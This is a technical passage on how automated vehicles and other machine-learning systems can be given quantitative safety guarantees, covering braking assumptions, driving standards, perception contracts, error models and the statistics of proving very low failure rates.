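An engineer could be more cautious and assume that the front car can brake harder. The table applies the formula to the same two cars with different values. The last column shows how many cars could pass a point in one lane each hour if every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly this gap.

| Hardest braking allowed for in front | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Cars per hour in one lane |
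|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | about 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | about 1,440 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | about 1,030 |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the rear car treats every car ahead as already stopped. This is the worst case for any car that doesn't reverse, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic. The lane would carry about a third fewer cars than with a limit of 8 m/s². In practice, the rear car might do worse than the table suggests, because human drivers would move into the long gap and the rear car would have to brake each time.

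Changing lanes raises the same problem. A developer could interpret care as never making anyone else slow down. In dense traffic, the car might then wait a very long time at the end of a slip road for a large enough gap.

Measurement cannot determine how much caution is enough, because more caution means fewer collisions but takes up more road space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. When the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, surveyed precedents, it found only two (IEEE, 2022). A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would give the 45.4 m gap in the example. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping counts any braking demand above 5 m/s²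 as an emergency manoeuvre.

A value that is right today may also become wrong because of the cars that rely on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people may drive more aggressively around automated vehicles once they are used to them. This illustrates Jackson's point that a description of the surroundings has to be true after the machine is introduced. The same problem limits simulation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a simulator can predict the accident rate of one driving program well and still fail for the next, because the new program may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction.

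### What the standards settle

IEEE 2846-2022, *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems*, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider. It covers common scenarios, such as following another road user, meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, or approaching a junction where a parked bus blocks the view. For each scenario, it lists the properties that need a limit, such as speed, braking or response time, separately for pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles. IEEE's overview of the draft defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

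The draft expresses these limits as symbols. When one vehicle follows another road user, the draft assumes that the road user ahead brakes at no more than $\beta_{\max}$, and the developer has to supply the number. One manufacturer could choose 8 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and both would have considered the assumption.

The range is much wider for pedestrians. A literature review that accompanies the standard found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere at junctions, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s in one group of studies, which is roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinters. The braking car from the earlier example needs 3 s to stop from 15 m/s. In that time a pedestrian covers 4.5 m at 1.5 m/s, 13.8 m at 4.6 m/s and 37 m at 12.4 m/s. A car that assumed the highest speed would have to slow down for anyone within 37 m of its lane, so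 it would hardly move on most city streets.

The standard also doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system, according to the working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. A developer could assume a well-chosen maximum pedestrian speed, and the car could still fail to see the pedestrian.

Two later documents fill some of the gaps. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), or IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions. Developers first identify the scenarios and road users that matter in the conditions they are designing the car for. They then decide which assumptions apply and update them as the scene develops. For instance, a limit that suits a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may no longer suit one who has started to run. Finally, they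 check whether the safety model performs as they want with the chosen values.

The other document is an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which covers additional scenarios and road users. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was on sale and the group planned to publish it formally that summer. The report lists eight companies with a vote in the group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. The firms that choose the numbers for their own cars are also writing the rules on how to choose them. They have the best data for this, but they also have an interest in values that let their cars keep moving.

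### Triggering conditions and limits on use

IEEE 2846 deals with how other road users move. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken and all software follows its specification. One of its central terms is *triggering condition*, a specific condition in a driving scene that contributes to hazardous behaviour by causing the system to react.

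Suppose a bus carries a life-size photograph of a person on its back. The detector in the car behind mistakes the photograph for a pedestrian in the lane, and the car brakes as hard as it can. The photograph is the triggering condition, and the detector's inability to recognise it as a picture is the weakness. Neither is dangerous alone, but together they cause the hazard, which is the sudden stop. This leads to an accident if the next driver is following too closely. That driver may have kept a sensible distance for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but this one brakes at 10 m/s².

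The standard asks developers to look for such conditions systematically and judge the risk from each. It also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers can test the known scenarios and improve the system, but they can only search for the unknown ones by driving, simulating and analysing until they have reason to believe that the remaining risk is small.

If the developers can't remove a weakness, they can restrict where and when people use the car. Suppose the detector fails in heavy rain. If the engineers only hope that no more than 10 mm of rain will fall in an hour, that limit is an assumption. Once they write it into the operational design domain, the car must not start in heavier rain, and must stop driving itself if such rain begins.

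Restrictions of this kind work only if the car, or somebody responsible for it, can detect whether the condition holds. A map and a satellite receiver can keep the car on approved roads, and software can enforce a top speed. A restriction on rain requires a sensor that measures rain well enough. The car also needs a safe way to stop driving when the condition no longer holds. If heavy rain starts while the car is in the middle lane, the car has to reach the hard shoulder in conditions that its guarantee excludes, so the engineers need a second, weaker guarantee for that manoeuvre.

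Some assumptions can't be turned into limits on use. One example is the assumption that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², because an automated car's operators don't control the other cars on a public road. They could keep it on private roads where they control every vehicle, as in a warehouse or a mine. On a public road, they have to estimate how often the assumption will be false and decide whether that is acceptable.

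### Can a model of the open world support a guarantee?

In road traffic, a few numbers about speed and braking describe much of what matters about other road users. Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for AI systems with much broader tasks, including medical research. In their approach, a mathematical *world model* predicts how each output of the AI would change its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model. In Jackson's terms, the world model corresponds to E, the description of the surroundings, and the safety specification to the requirement R.

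Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities, and at level 4 somebody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so the proof needs no model. One system can mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

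People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier check all of them. The safe following distance already works this way, since it covers every way the front car could brake at up to 8 m/s² without predicting what its driver will do.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they have three answers. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a behaviour that is proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

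$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, the bound is 96.5% for an hour but only 2.7% for 100 hours. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Still, the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which has to come from observing the world rather than from the proof.

The second answer is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events, not just the one in which a plan succeeds, and people might not be able to audit the AI's picture of the world. The third answer, which is the strongest, is that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

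Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that strong guarantees of this kind will be available soon. He notes that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the result covered only bugs in the program. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

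Dickson's other objections are about scale and trust. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, which is far from predicting what a new virus would do to a human body over several years. Data about starting conditions are also scarce. A team at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain. He expects AI to help prove theorems but sees little evidence that it will soon help with modelling. And a buyer who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily check that it describes the machine they were given.

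Several replies accuse Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than anyone made. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not require a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can include a probability of harm. Another commenter notes that nobody has to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. However, this narrower guarantee doesn't cover a harmful sequence that is missing from the list.

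Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever exists. He gives the example of bridges, where engineers have rules for safe designs and a computer could prove that a new design follows them. The history of bridges partly supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But such a proof relies on the rules being right, which engineers learned from materials tests and collapses. Another commenter raises a harder case. A programmer may be able to prove that a program does what it should, but would need a model of somebody else's server to prove that the program will never trigger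 an unknown fault in it.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is a *sound over-approximation*, one that includes everything that can happen and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For the same reason, the model may not need complete data about starting conditions. She would add a monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. She would also verify some systems only for short periods at a time.

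A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The remark about monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks the condition. The real disagreement is about whether useful over-approximations are feasible. "People may do anything" is a sound over-approximation of human behaviour, but it leaves the system almost nothing it can safely do, as does assuming that the car in front can brake without limit. Traffic models can use tighter assumptions because tyres and muscles limit how fast vehicles and people can change their movement. Another commenter asks what the equivalent limit would be for human psychology, if the danger is an AI that manipulates people, and nobody in the exchange offers one.

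The largest practical attempt, the Safeguarded AI programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. Dalrymple set up the programme and Ammann now directs it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it will build general tools for mathematical assurance instead of concentrating on the control of physical systems. His leading candidate for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure. He attributes the change to the faster progress of AI and the quicker feedback in information technology, not to any failure to model the physical world. A firewall is nonetheless easier to model, since much of what surrounds it is also software.

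In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit. Dickson also saw modelling and specification as the main difficulty, but Ammann expects AI to help with those too.

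Other researchers hope to learn the world model instead of writing it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI refine a predictive model as it acts and also build a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can use. In earlier work cited in the proposal, researchers could measure the error of such simplifications, but the combined system is still a plan. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. For example, a traffic model could correctly predict how 999 of 1,000 cars brake but be wrong about the one that brakes hard, at 10 m/s².

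## How do sensing and perception errors affect the system's guarantee?

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a detector makes a car safe. The braking car has ten images in which to recognise the pedestrian before it is too late to stop. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of images, and a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it misses all ten is then

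$$0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one approach in ten billion. Now suppose that in one scene in a thousand, glare from a low sun hides the pedestrian in every image, while misses in all other scenes are independent as before. The chance becomes

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 10^{-10} \approx 10^{-3}$$

The average miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.09%, but the car fails to brake in time ten million times as often. Engineers who only count missed images over a large, mixed collection could hardly tell the two detectors apart. The table adds two more detectors with the same average.

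| How the misses occur | Average miss rate | Chance of missing all ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in any image | 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Independently, but only beyond 26 m | 10% | 10⁻⁷ |
| In every image of one scene in a thousand, otherwise independently | 10.09% | 10⁻³ |
| In spells that last ten images on average | 10% | 4% |

The detector in the second row recognises everybody within 26 m and misses 20% of people further away. If half of the test images show people within 26 m, its average miss rate is 10%, but recognising them at that range is too late to help. In the last row, a miss is followed by another miss nine times out of ten, so the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. To judge what a detector contributes to safety, engineers need to know which pedestrians it misses, at what distance and for how long.

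### Lapses that last

The effect of a lapse also depends on what the software does afterwards. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated cars that find obstacles by *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. They altered the detector's output directly and observed two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a distance from the car in front. When cars followed another on the highway, none crashed with unaltered output, but 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the car in front vanished from the output for more than 0.4 s.

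These collisions happened after the missing car reappeared. The software treated it as a new object and assessed the danger from scratch, so on average it started braking 0.6 s too late.

A lapse of 0.4 s removes four of the braking car's ten images, but one recognition in the other six is enough. However, braking on a single recognition can make a car stop for obstacles that aren't there. When Ganiuly and colleagues inserted a phantom obstacle, the simulated car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s. Acting only on obstacles that appeared in three consecutive images cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Under this rule, the braking car would need three recognitions in a row among its ten images. Even with independent misses, the chance of failing to brake in time would rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.5%.

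Ganiuly and colleagues also tried a cautious fallback, in which the car slows down when detections become unstable. It reduced the collision rate after a disappearance from 27.3% to 9.4% but lengthened journeys by 6.8%. These percentages don't estimate how often real cars crash, because the researchers inserted every error themselves and did not measure how often such errors occur.

Engineers can also assume that long lapses don't happen. Yang and Ozay do this for sensing, the physical measurement itself, by assuming that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are lost. If the braking car loses at most three of any ten images, at least seven arrive in every approach. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it fails on all seven is 10⁻⁷.

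The length of the window over which losses are counted matters. An average loss of 30% would allow the camera to lose all ten images of one approach if it lost fewer at other times. A limit of 30 in any 100 images is the same proportion, but it allows 30 losses in a row, a gap of 3 s in which the car travels 45 m. To prove that the car is safe under a limit of three in ten, an engineer has to consider all 176 patterns of loss that the limit allows in ten images. The worst is probably the loss of the three images taken closest to the pedestrian, in which the pedestrian appears largest.

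A limit on lost measurements doesn't cover perception errors, which are mistakes in interpreting measurements that do arrive. For example, the detector may overlook the person in an image.

### Which errors can the controller tolerate?

For perception, engineers can write down which errors the rest of the system tolerates. Suppose the braking car's detector now reports a distance to the pedestrian in every image, and the software brakes when the reported distance is 30 m or less. The car needs 26.25 m to stop and moves 1.5 m between images. In the worst case, one image gives just over 30 m and the car has to wait for the next. It still stops in time if no report exceeds the true distance by more than

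$$30 - 26.25 - 1.5 = 2.25 \text{ m}$$

If the detector underestimates the distance, the car brakes early, which may annoy the driver behind but doesn't endanger the pedestrian. A detector with an average error of 3 m could therefore be safe if it always underestimates, while one with an average error of 1 m could be unsafe if it occasionally overestimates by 5 m.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turn this idea into a general method. They begin with a controller that always knows the true state, such as the car's position and heading in its lane. This ideal system needs an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out accidents. For example, the invariant might be that the car is between the lane markings and not heading out of them too steeply. They then ask, for each true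 state, which estimates, even if wrong, would lead the controller to an action that preserves the invariant. A *perception contract* is a formula that allows only such pairs of true state and estimate.

The amount of perception error a system can tolerate depends on its state and on the invariant it must maintain. A car in the middle of its lane and parallel to the road can tolerate a larger position error than a car at the edge. Astorga and colleagues describe an invariant that requires the car to move closer to the centre line at every step. An ideal controller can do this, but when a real car is almost on the line, even a tiny error can put its estimated position on the wrong side and make it steer away from the line. No realistic detector could satisfy a contract based on that invariant, so they relaxed it to apply only when the car is some way from the line, which is enough to keep the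 car in its lane.

Writing such a contract by hand is difficult, so a program does it. The program starts from images labeled with their true states and proposes a formula that covers all the network's estimates for them. A checker then searches for a pair of true state and estimate that fits the formula but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the program revises the formula. Astorga and colleagues used this method on a lane-following electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between crop rows.

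Li, Yang and colleagues give names to the two conditions that such a contract has to meet, in the landing study described below:

- *Conformance*: in every state that the system can reach, the real perception module's estimate is one that the contract allows.
- *Correctness*: the system stays safe whenever the estimates are ones that the contract allows.

If correctness and conformance both hold, the real system is safe, provided that the model of the surroundings includes everything the surroundings can do, such as how far a car may skid. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods because it involves only the contract, the controller and this model. They can't prove conformance because nobody has a mathematical description of every image a camera could take from a given position. They can only test it, and only where other instruments can establish the true state.

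### A contract for landing

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies such tests to a simulated aircraft that starts its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m above the ground. A neural network, a learned function made of many simple connected units, finds marked points on the runway in the camera image. A geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's position and angle. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway.

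For each true state, the contract allows all estimates within a certain radius of a typical one. A larger radius makes the contract easier to meet but may allow errors that take the aircraft out of its boxes. When the algorithm can't prove that an approach is safe, it divides the starting positions more finely and removes the lighting conditions in which the estimates are worst. After 12 rounds, it had a contract and a set of lighting conditions for which the proof of correctness succeeded.

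The remaining conditions depended on the combination of general brightness and sun angle, not on brightness alone. In nearly normal general light, the sun at certain low angles caused so much glare that the network could not detect the runway markings. In dimmer light, the sun at the same angles compensated for the darkness, and the estimates were accurate enough. An engineer testing general brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects.

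The real perception software conformed to the contract in 92.4% of 40,000 samples. The study uses a standard inequality to relate this share, $\hat{p}$, to the true share *p* for the same mix of states and lighting. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p \geq \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For *n* = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true share would be at least 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that were not used to fit the contract, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, this probably makes little difference.

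The gap between 91.5% and 100% is more serious, because the theorem needs every estimate to conform. The study therefore proves that the aircraft would be safe if its perception always conformed, and shows that it usually does. In 30 simulated landings in the permitted lighting, about 14 estimates per landing did not conform, but all 30 aircraft stayed inside their boxes, which suggests that the remaining errors are mostly harmless. However, 30 successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Outside the permitted lighting, eight of ten landings failed, so the algorithm had not removed those conditions needlessly.

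The result was similar for a drone flying through a series of gates, although its contract was much weaker, with 72.4% of the samples conforming to it. All 20 flights in the permitted conditions were safe, and 19 of the 20 flights outside them failed. Li, Yang and colleagues warn that the measured conformance applies only while states and lighting occur in the same proportions as in the samples, which is an assumption about the data.

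### Working backwards from an accident

Engineers can also work backward from the accident to the estimates that would cause it. The braking car with the 30 m rule brakes too late exactly when the detector estimates more than 30 m for every image taken at 26.25 m or more. The *weakest assumption* that keeps the car safe is therefore that the detector estimates 30 m or less for at least one of these images. The limit of 2.25 m on every image is much stricter than necessary.

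Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated this calculation for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. The aircraft has to stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction. The method has five steps:

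1. Divide positions and headings into ranges, and describe the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states with steps between them.
2. Check that the aircraft stays within its limits when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger comes from perception.
3. Let the estimates be wrong in any way, and mark all states in which the aircraft has broken a limit.
4. Work backwards and mark every state from which the aircraft will break a limit whatever the network estimates next.
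5. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state. The sequences of estimates that remain are the weakest assumption.

The simplest version has three ranges each for position and heading, so the network can give nine estimates. Suppose the aircraft is near the right-hand edge and heading further right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the angle limit, so it has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left, so all three are acceptable, although one has the wrong position and another has the wrong heading. Conventional testing would count those two as errors.

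This rule applies to single images, which makes it easy to test, but such rules are stricter than the weakest assumption. In the braking example, the corresponding rule is that the detector must give a distance of 30 m or less on the last image from which the car can still stop. The weakest assumption would also accept a detector that fails on this image after succeeding on an earlier one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived an assumption about the estimates alone, which software could monitor without knowing the aircraft's true position. This assumption has seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. When they divided position into 101 ranges, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the calculation took about 80 seconds on a laptop. So the method doesn't depend on a very coarse model, but someone must still show that the model matches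 the real aircraft.

The calculation does not depend on the network, so its result applies to any network, but it does not show whether a particular network satisfies the assumption. To estimate this, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran two networks of different accuracy on 11,108 images and counted how often each true state led to each estimate. For both networks, the probability of violating the estimates-only assumption approached 1 as the aircraft taxied for longer. A violation does not necessarily lead to an accident, because an assumption that ignores the true position must also rule out some harmless estimates. However, a monitor based on this assumption would interrupt almost every sufficiently long journey.

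### From a table of errors to a probability

Counts like these form a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the detector reports each possible class for each true class. The matrix and the controller's rules together give the probability of each change in the system's state.

Suppose a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing takes three more images before it gets there. Its speed level can be fast, slow or stopped. The car drops one level when its detector reports "pedestrian", holds its speed when it reports "other object", and goes up one level when it reports "nothing", unless it is already fast. Once stopped, it stays stopped. When the detector is looking at a pedestrian, it reports "pedestrian" in 90% of images, "other object" in 6% and "nothing" in 4%. A fast car therefore becomes slow with probability 0.90 and otherwise stays fast. A slow car stops with probability 0.90, stays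 slow with probability 0.06 and speeds up with probability 0.04.

| | Fast | Slow | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one image | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
| After two images | 0.046 | 0.144 | 0.810 |
| After three images | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 |

Each row is calculated from the one above. For example, the 0.144 in the third row is 0.100 × 0.90 + 0.900 × 0.06. The car stops in time with a probability of 94.0%. This would be 97.2% if all the detector's errors were "other object", and 89.1% if they were all "nothing". The detector recognises 90% of pedestrians in all three cases, but the car is almost four times as likely to fail when every error is "nothing" as when every error is "other object".

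This kind of calculation uses a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. It therefore assumes that an error in one image doesn't affect the chance of an error in the next. If glare causes errors in all three images, the errors are not independent, and the table is wrong for the same reason as the figure of 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers can add glare as a separate condition with its own confusion matrix, but only if they anticipate it and collect enough images of it.

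Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, use such chains in the opposite direction, to find out how good the detector has to be. Pacti is a program that calculates with assume-guarantee contracts. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the controller, it works out a contract for the missing part. In their example, a car approaches a crossing at a distance *d* between 1 and 10, in unspecified units. The system must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*). From a series of Markov chains, they find that the controller achieves at least 1.58*T* − 0.622, where *T* is the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. The detector is therefore good enough if

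$$1.58\,T - 0.622 \geq 0.99(1 - 0.1d)$$

which gives

$$T \geq 1.02 - 0.063d$$

The accuracy required of the detector falls with distance. It must recognise at least 95.7% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 70.5% at 5. From about 6.7 onwards, the requirement stays at 60%.

The numbers are illustrative, and no regulator would accept them. At a distance of 1, the system has to behave correctly only 89.1% of the time. Even for a detector that never misses a pedestrian, the controller's formula gives no more than 95.8%, so guaranteeing 99% would require *T* to exceed 1. The car may do better than this, because the formula is too cautious at high detection rates. It is a straight line drawn below the results of the chains, so that it holds however the errors divide among the other classes. Incer and colleagues calculated the line only for the detection rates they sampled.

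### Mixing proofs with tests

A confusion matrix averages over conditions and so assigns the detector the same uncertainty in all of them, although engineers may know that some are safe. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses such knowledge. Its example is an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead in three ways. The radar's maker guarantees a maximum error if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does the same if there is no rain or snow. The third measurement comes from a camera with a learned component and has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three values.

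When both makers' conditions hold, two of the three values are close to the truth. The median always lies between those two, so it is accurate even if the camera's value is absurd. The proof doesn't use probabilities or assume that the sensors fail independently. Whether they do becomes important when engineers rely on redundancy in other conditions. With this case proven, the developers can spend all their simulation time on narrow vehicles, rain and snow.

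Suppose the makers' conditions hold in 80% of the situations in which the brake will operate, and the proof covers the whole braking manoeuvre as well as the distance estimate. If 3,000 simulations of the other 20% produce no failures, the failure rate there is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Since the proof rules out failures in the first 80%, the overall rate is below about 0.02%. Without the proof, 3,000 failure-free simulations spread over all situations would only show that the overall rate is below about 0.1%.

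Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees for the same computing effort in two case studies, the emergency brake and a drone. The tool records which parts of a guarantee come from proofs, tests or outside assumptions, but it can't check the outside assumptions. In the example, these include the makers' guarantees, the 80% figure and the realism of the simulator. If it rains more than expected where people drive, the 0.02% figure is too low even if every proof and simulation is correct.

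### A year of driving

Estimating an accident rate requires modelling more than a single approach or manoeuvre. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models 9,100 hours of driving, about a year without a break. The modelled car is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is above or below 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates at which the car moves between these states come from recordings of human drivers.

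In one set of experiments by Popov and colleagues, the car initially overlooked each new hazard with a probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, and responded perfectly to everything it noticed in time. They did not measure these values in a real detector, and they call both "likely very optimistic". At 10⁻³, the probability within the 9,100 hours was about 0.1% for a serious accident and 0.12% for a minor one. At 10⁻⁴, both probabilities were about a tenth as large.

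Where the errors occurred also mattered. Overlooking hazards between intersections contributed more to accidents than overlooking them at intersections when the speed was high, but less when it was low. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers first improve perception for fast driving between intersections. They could not have learned this from an average over all roads.

The absolute figures depend on another value that nobody measured, the chance that a hazard leads to an accident after the car notices it late. In a rough calculation with only ten hazards an hour, the car would meet 91,000 in 9,100 hours and overlook 91 of them at a rate of 10⁻³. The model gives a total accident probability of only 0.22%, so fewer than one overlooked hazard in 40,000 can end in an accident. The recordings suggest far more than ten hazards an hour, which would make the implied chance even smaller. If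 overlooking a hazard is more dangerous than that, the true accident rate is higher, even with the same detector.

The same caution applies to the finding that accidents depend more on the *driving policy*, the software that decides how to respond, than on perception. With a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident was 1.2%, about twelve times as high as with the less reliable of the two detectors. But the researchers chose both values, and the policy's is a rate over time while the detector's is a chance per hazard. Popov and colleagues recommend varying the unmeasured values to see which ones matter, and recording how many real hazards end in accidents. They add that such records give less precise rates for rarer events.

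## Can redundant sensors justify very low failure rates?

The rarer a failure is, the more driving it takes to measure its rate. Suppose a fleet drives for *n* hours without a failure. If failures occur at random at a true rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a run is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5% when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet runs for *n* hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 3/*n* per hour, because at any higher rate fewer than one fleet in 20 would run that long without a failure. For example, 30,000 failure-free hours support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 hours.

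Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. The target is then 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, and testing it directly requires three billion hours of driving without one. Ten million people who each drive 300 hours a year would need a year to drive that much. The test must be repeated whenever the driving software changes, because the new version may contain new faults.

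An annex to ISO 21448 uses the same formula to calculate the minimum test distance, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). If a failure happens before the end of the test, the developers have to start a new one, because driving on until the average looks better would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

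The problem remains when perception is tested on recorded images instead of by driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses German accident figures for 2019 to calculate how many labelled images a direct test of a car's perception would need. Under the most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

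### Testing the parts and multiplying

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three sensing subsystems that use different technologies. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three classify it as safe. The system makes a *safety-critical miss* when it mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a *safety-critical ghost* when it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. A ghost may cause the car to brake hard for no reason with another car close behind.

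The argument needs an assumption about how often two subsystems err together. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the events that two subsystems make the same kind of error. They are *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

$$P(r_1 \text{ and } r_2) \leq c \, P(r_1)\,P(r_2)$$

With *c* = 1, the two errors coincide no more often than independent errors would. With *c* = 10, an error in one subsystem makes the same error in the other at most ten times as likely as usual. The condition sets only an upper limit because errors that coincide less often than chance only help. It must hold for every pair of subsystems, for both misses and ghosts.

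The rest of the derivation is short. The vote produces a miss only if subsystems 1 and 2 both miss, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. If each subsystem misses with a probability of at most *p*, each pair contributes at most *cp*², so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*². The same is true of ghosts. The probability of either error is therefore at most

$$6\,c\,p^2$$

For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and *c* = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of error about 1.3 times in 100,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ examples can replace 10⁹. The 3/*n* rule requires about 230,000 failure-free hours, roughly 1/13,000 of the three billion needed to test the 10⁻⁹ target directly. The test remains far shorter than three billion hours even if the subsystems' errors are somewhat dependent. It grows to about 730,000 hours with *c* = 10 and 2.3 million with *c* = 100.

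However, the test doesn't provide evidence about *c*. If 230,000 hours pass without a joint miss, the 3/*n* rule shows only that joint misses happen at most 1.3 times in 100,000 hours. The same hours give the same bound for each subsystem alone, so they are compatible with subsystems that always fail together. Joint misses in the recordings could refute the independence assumption, but the recordings are far too short to confirm it.

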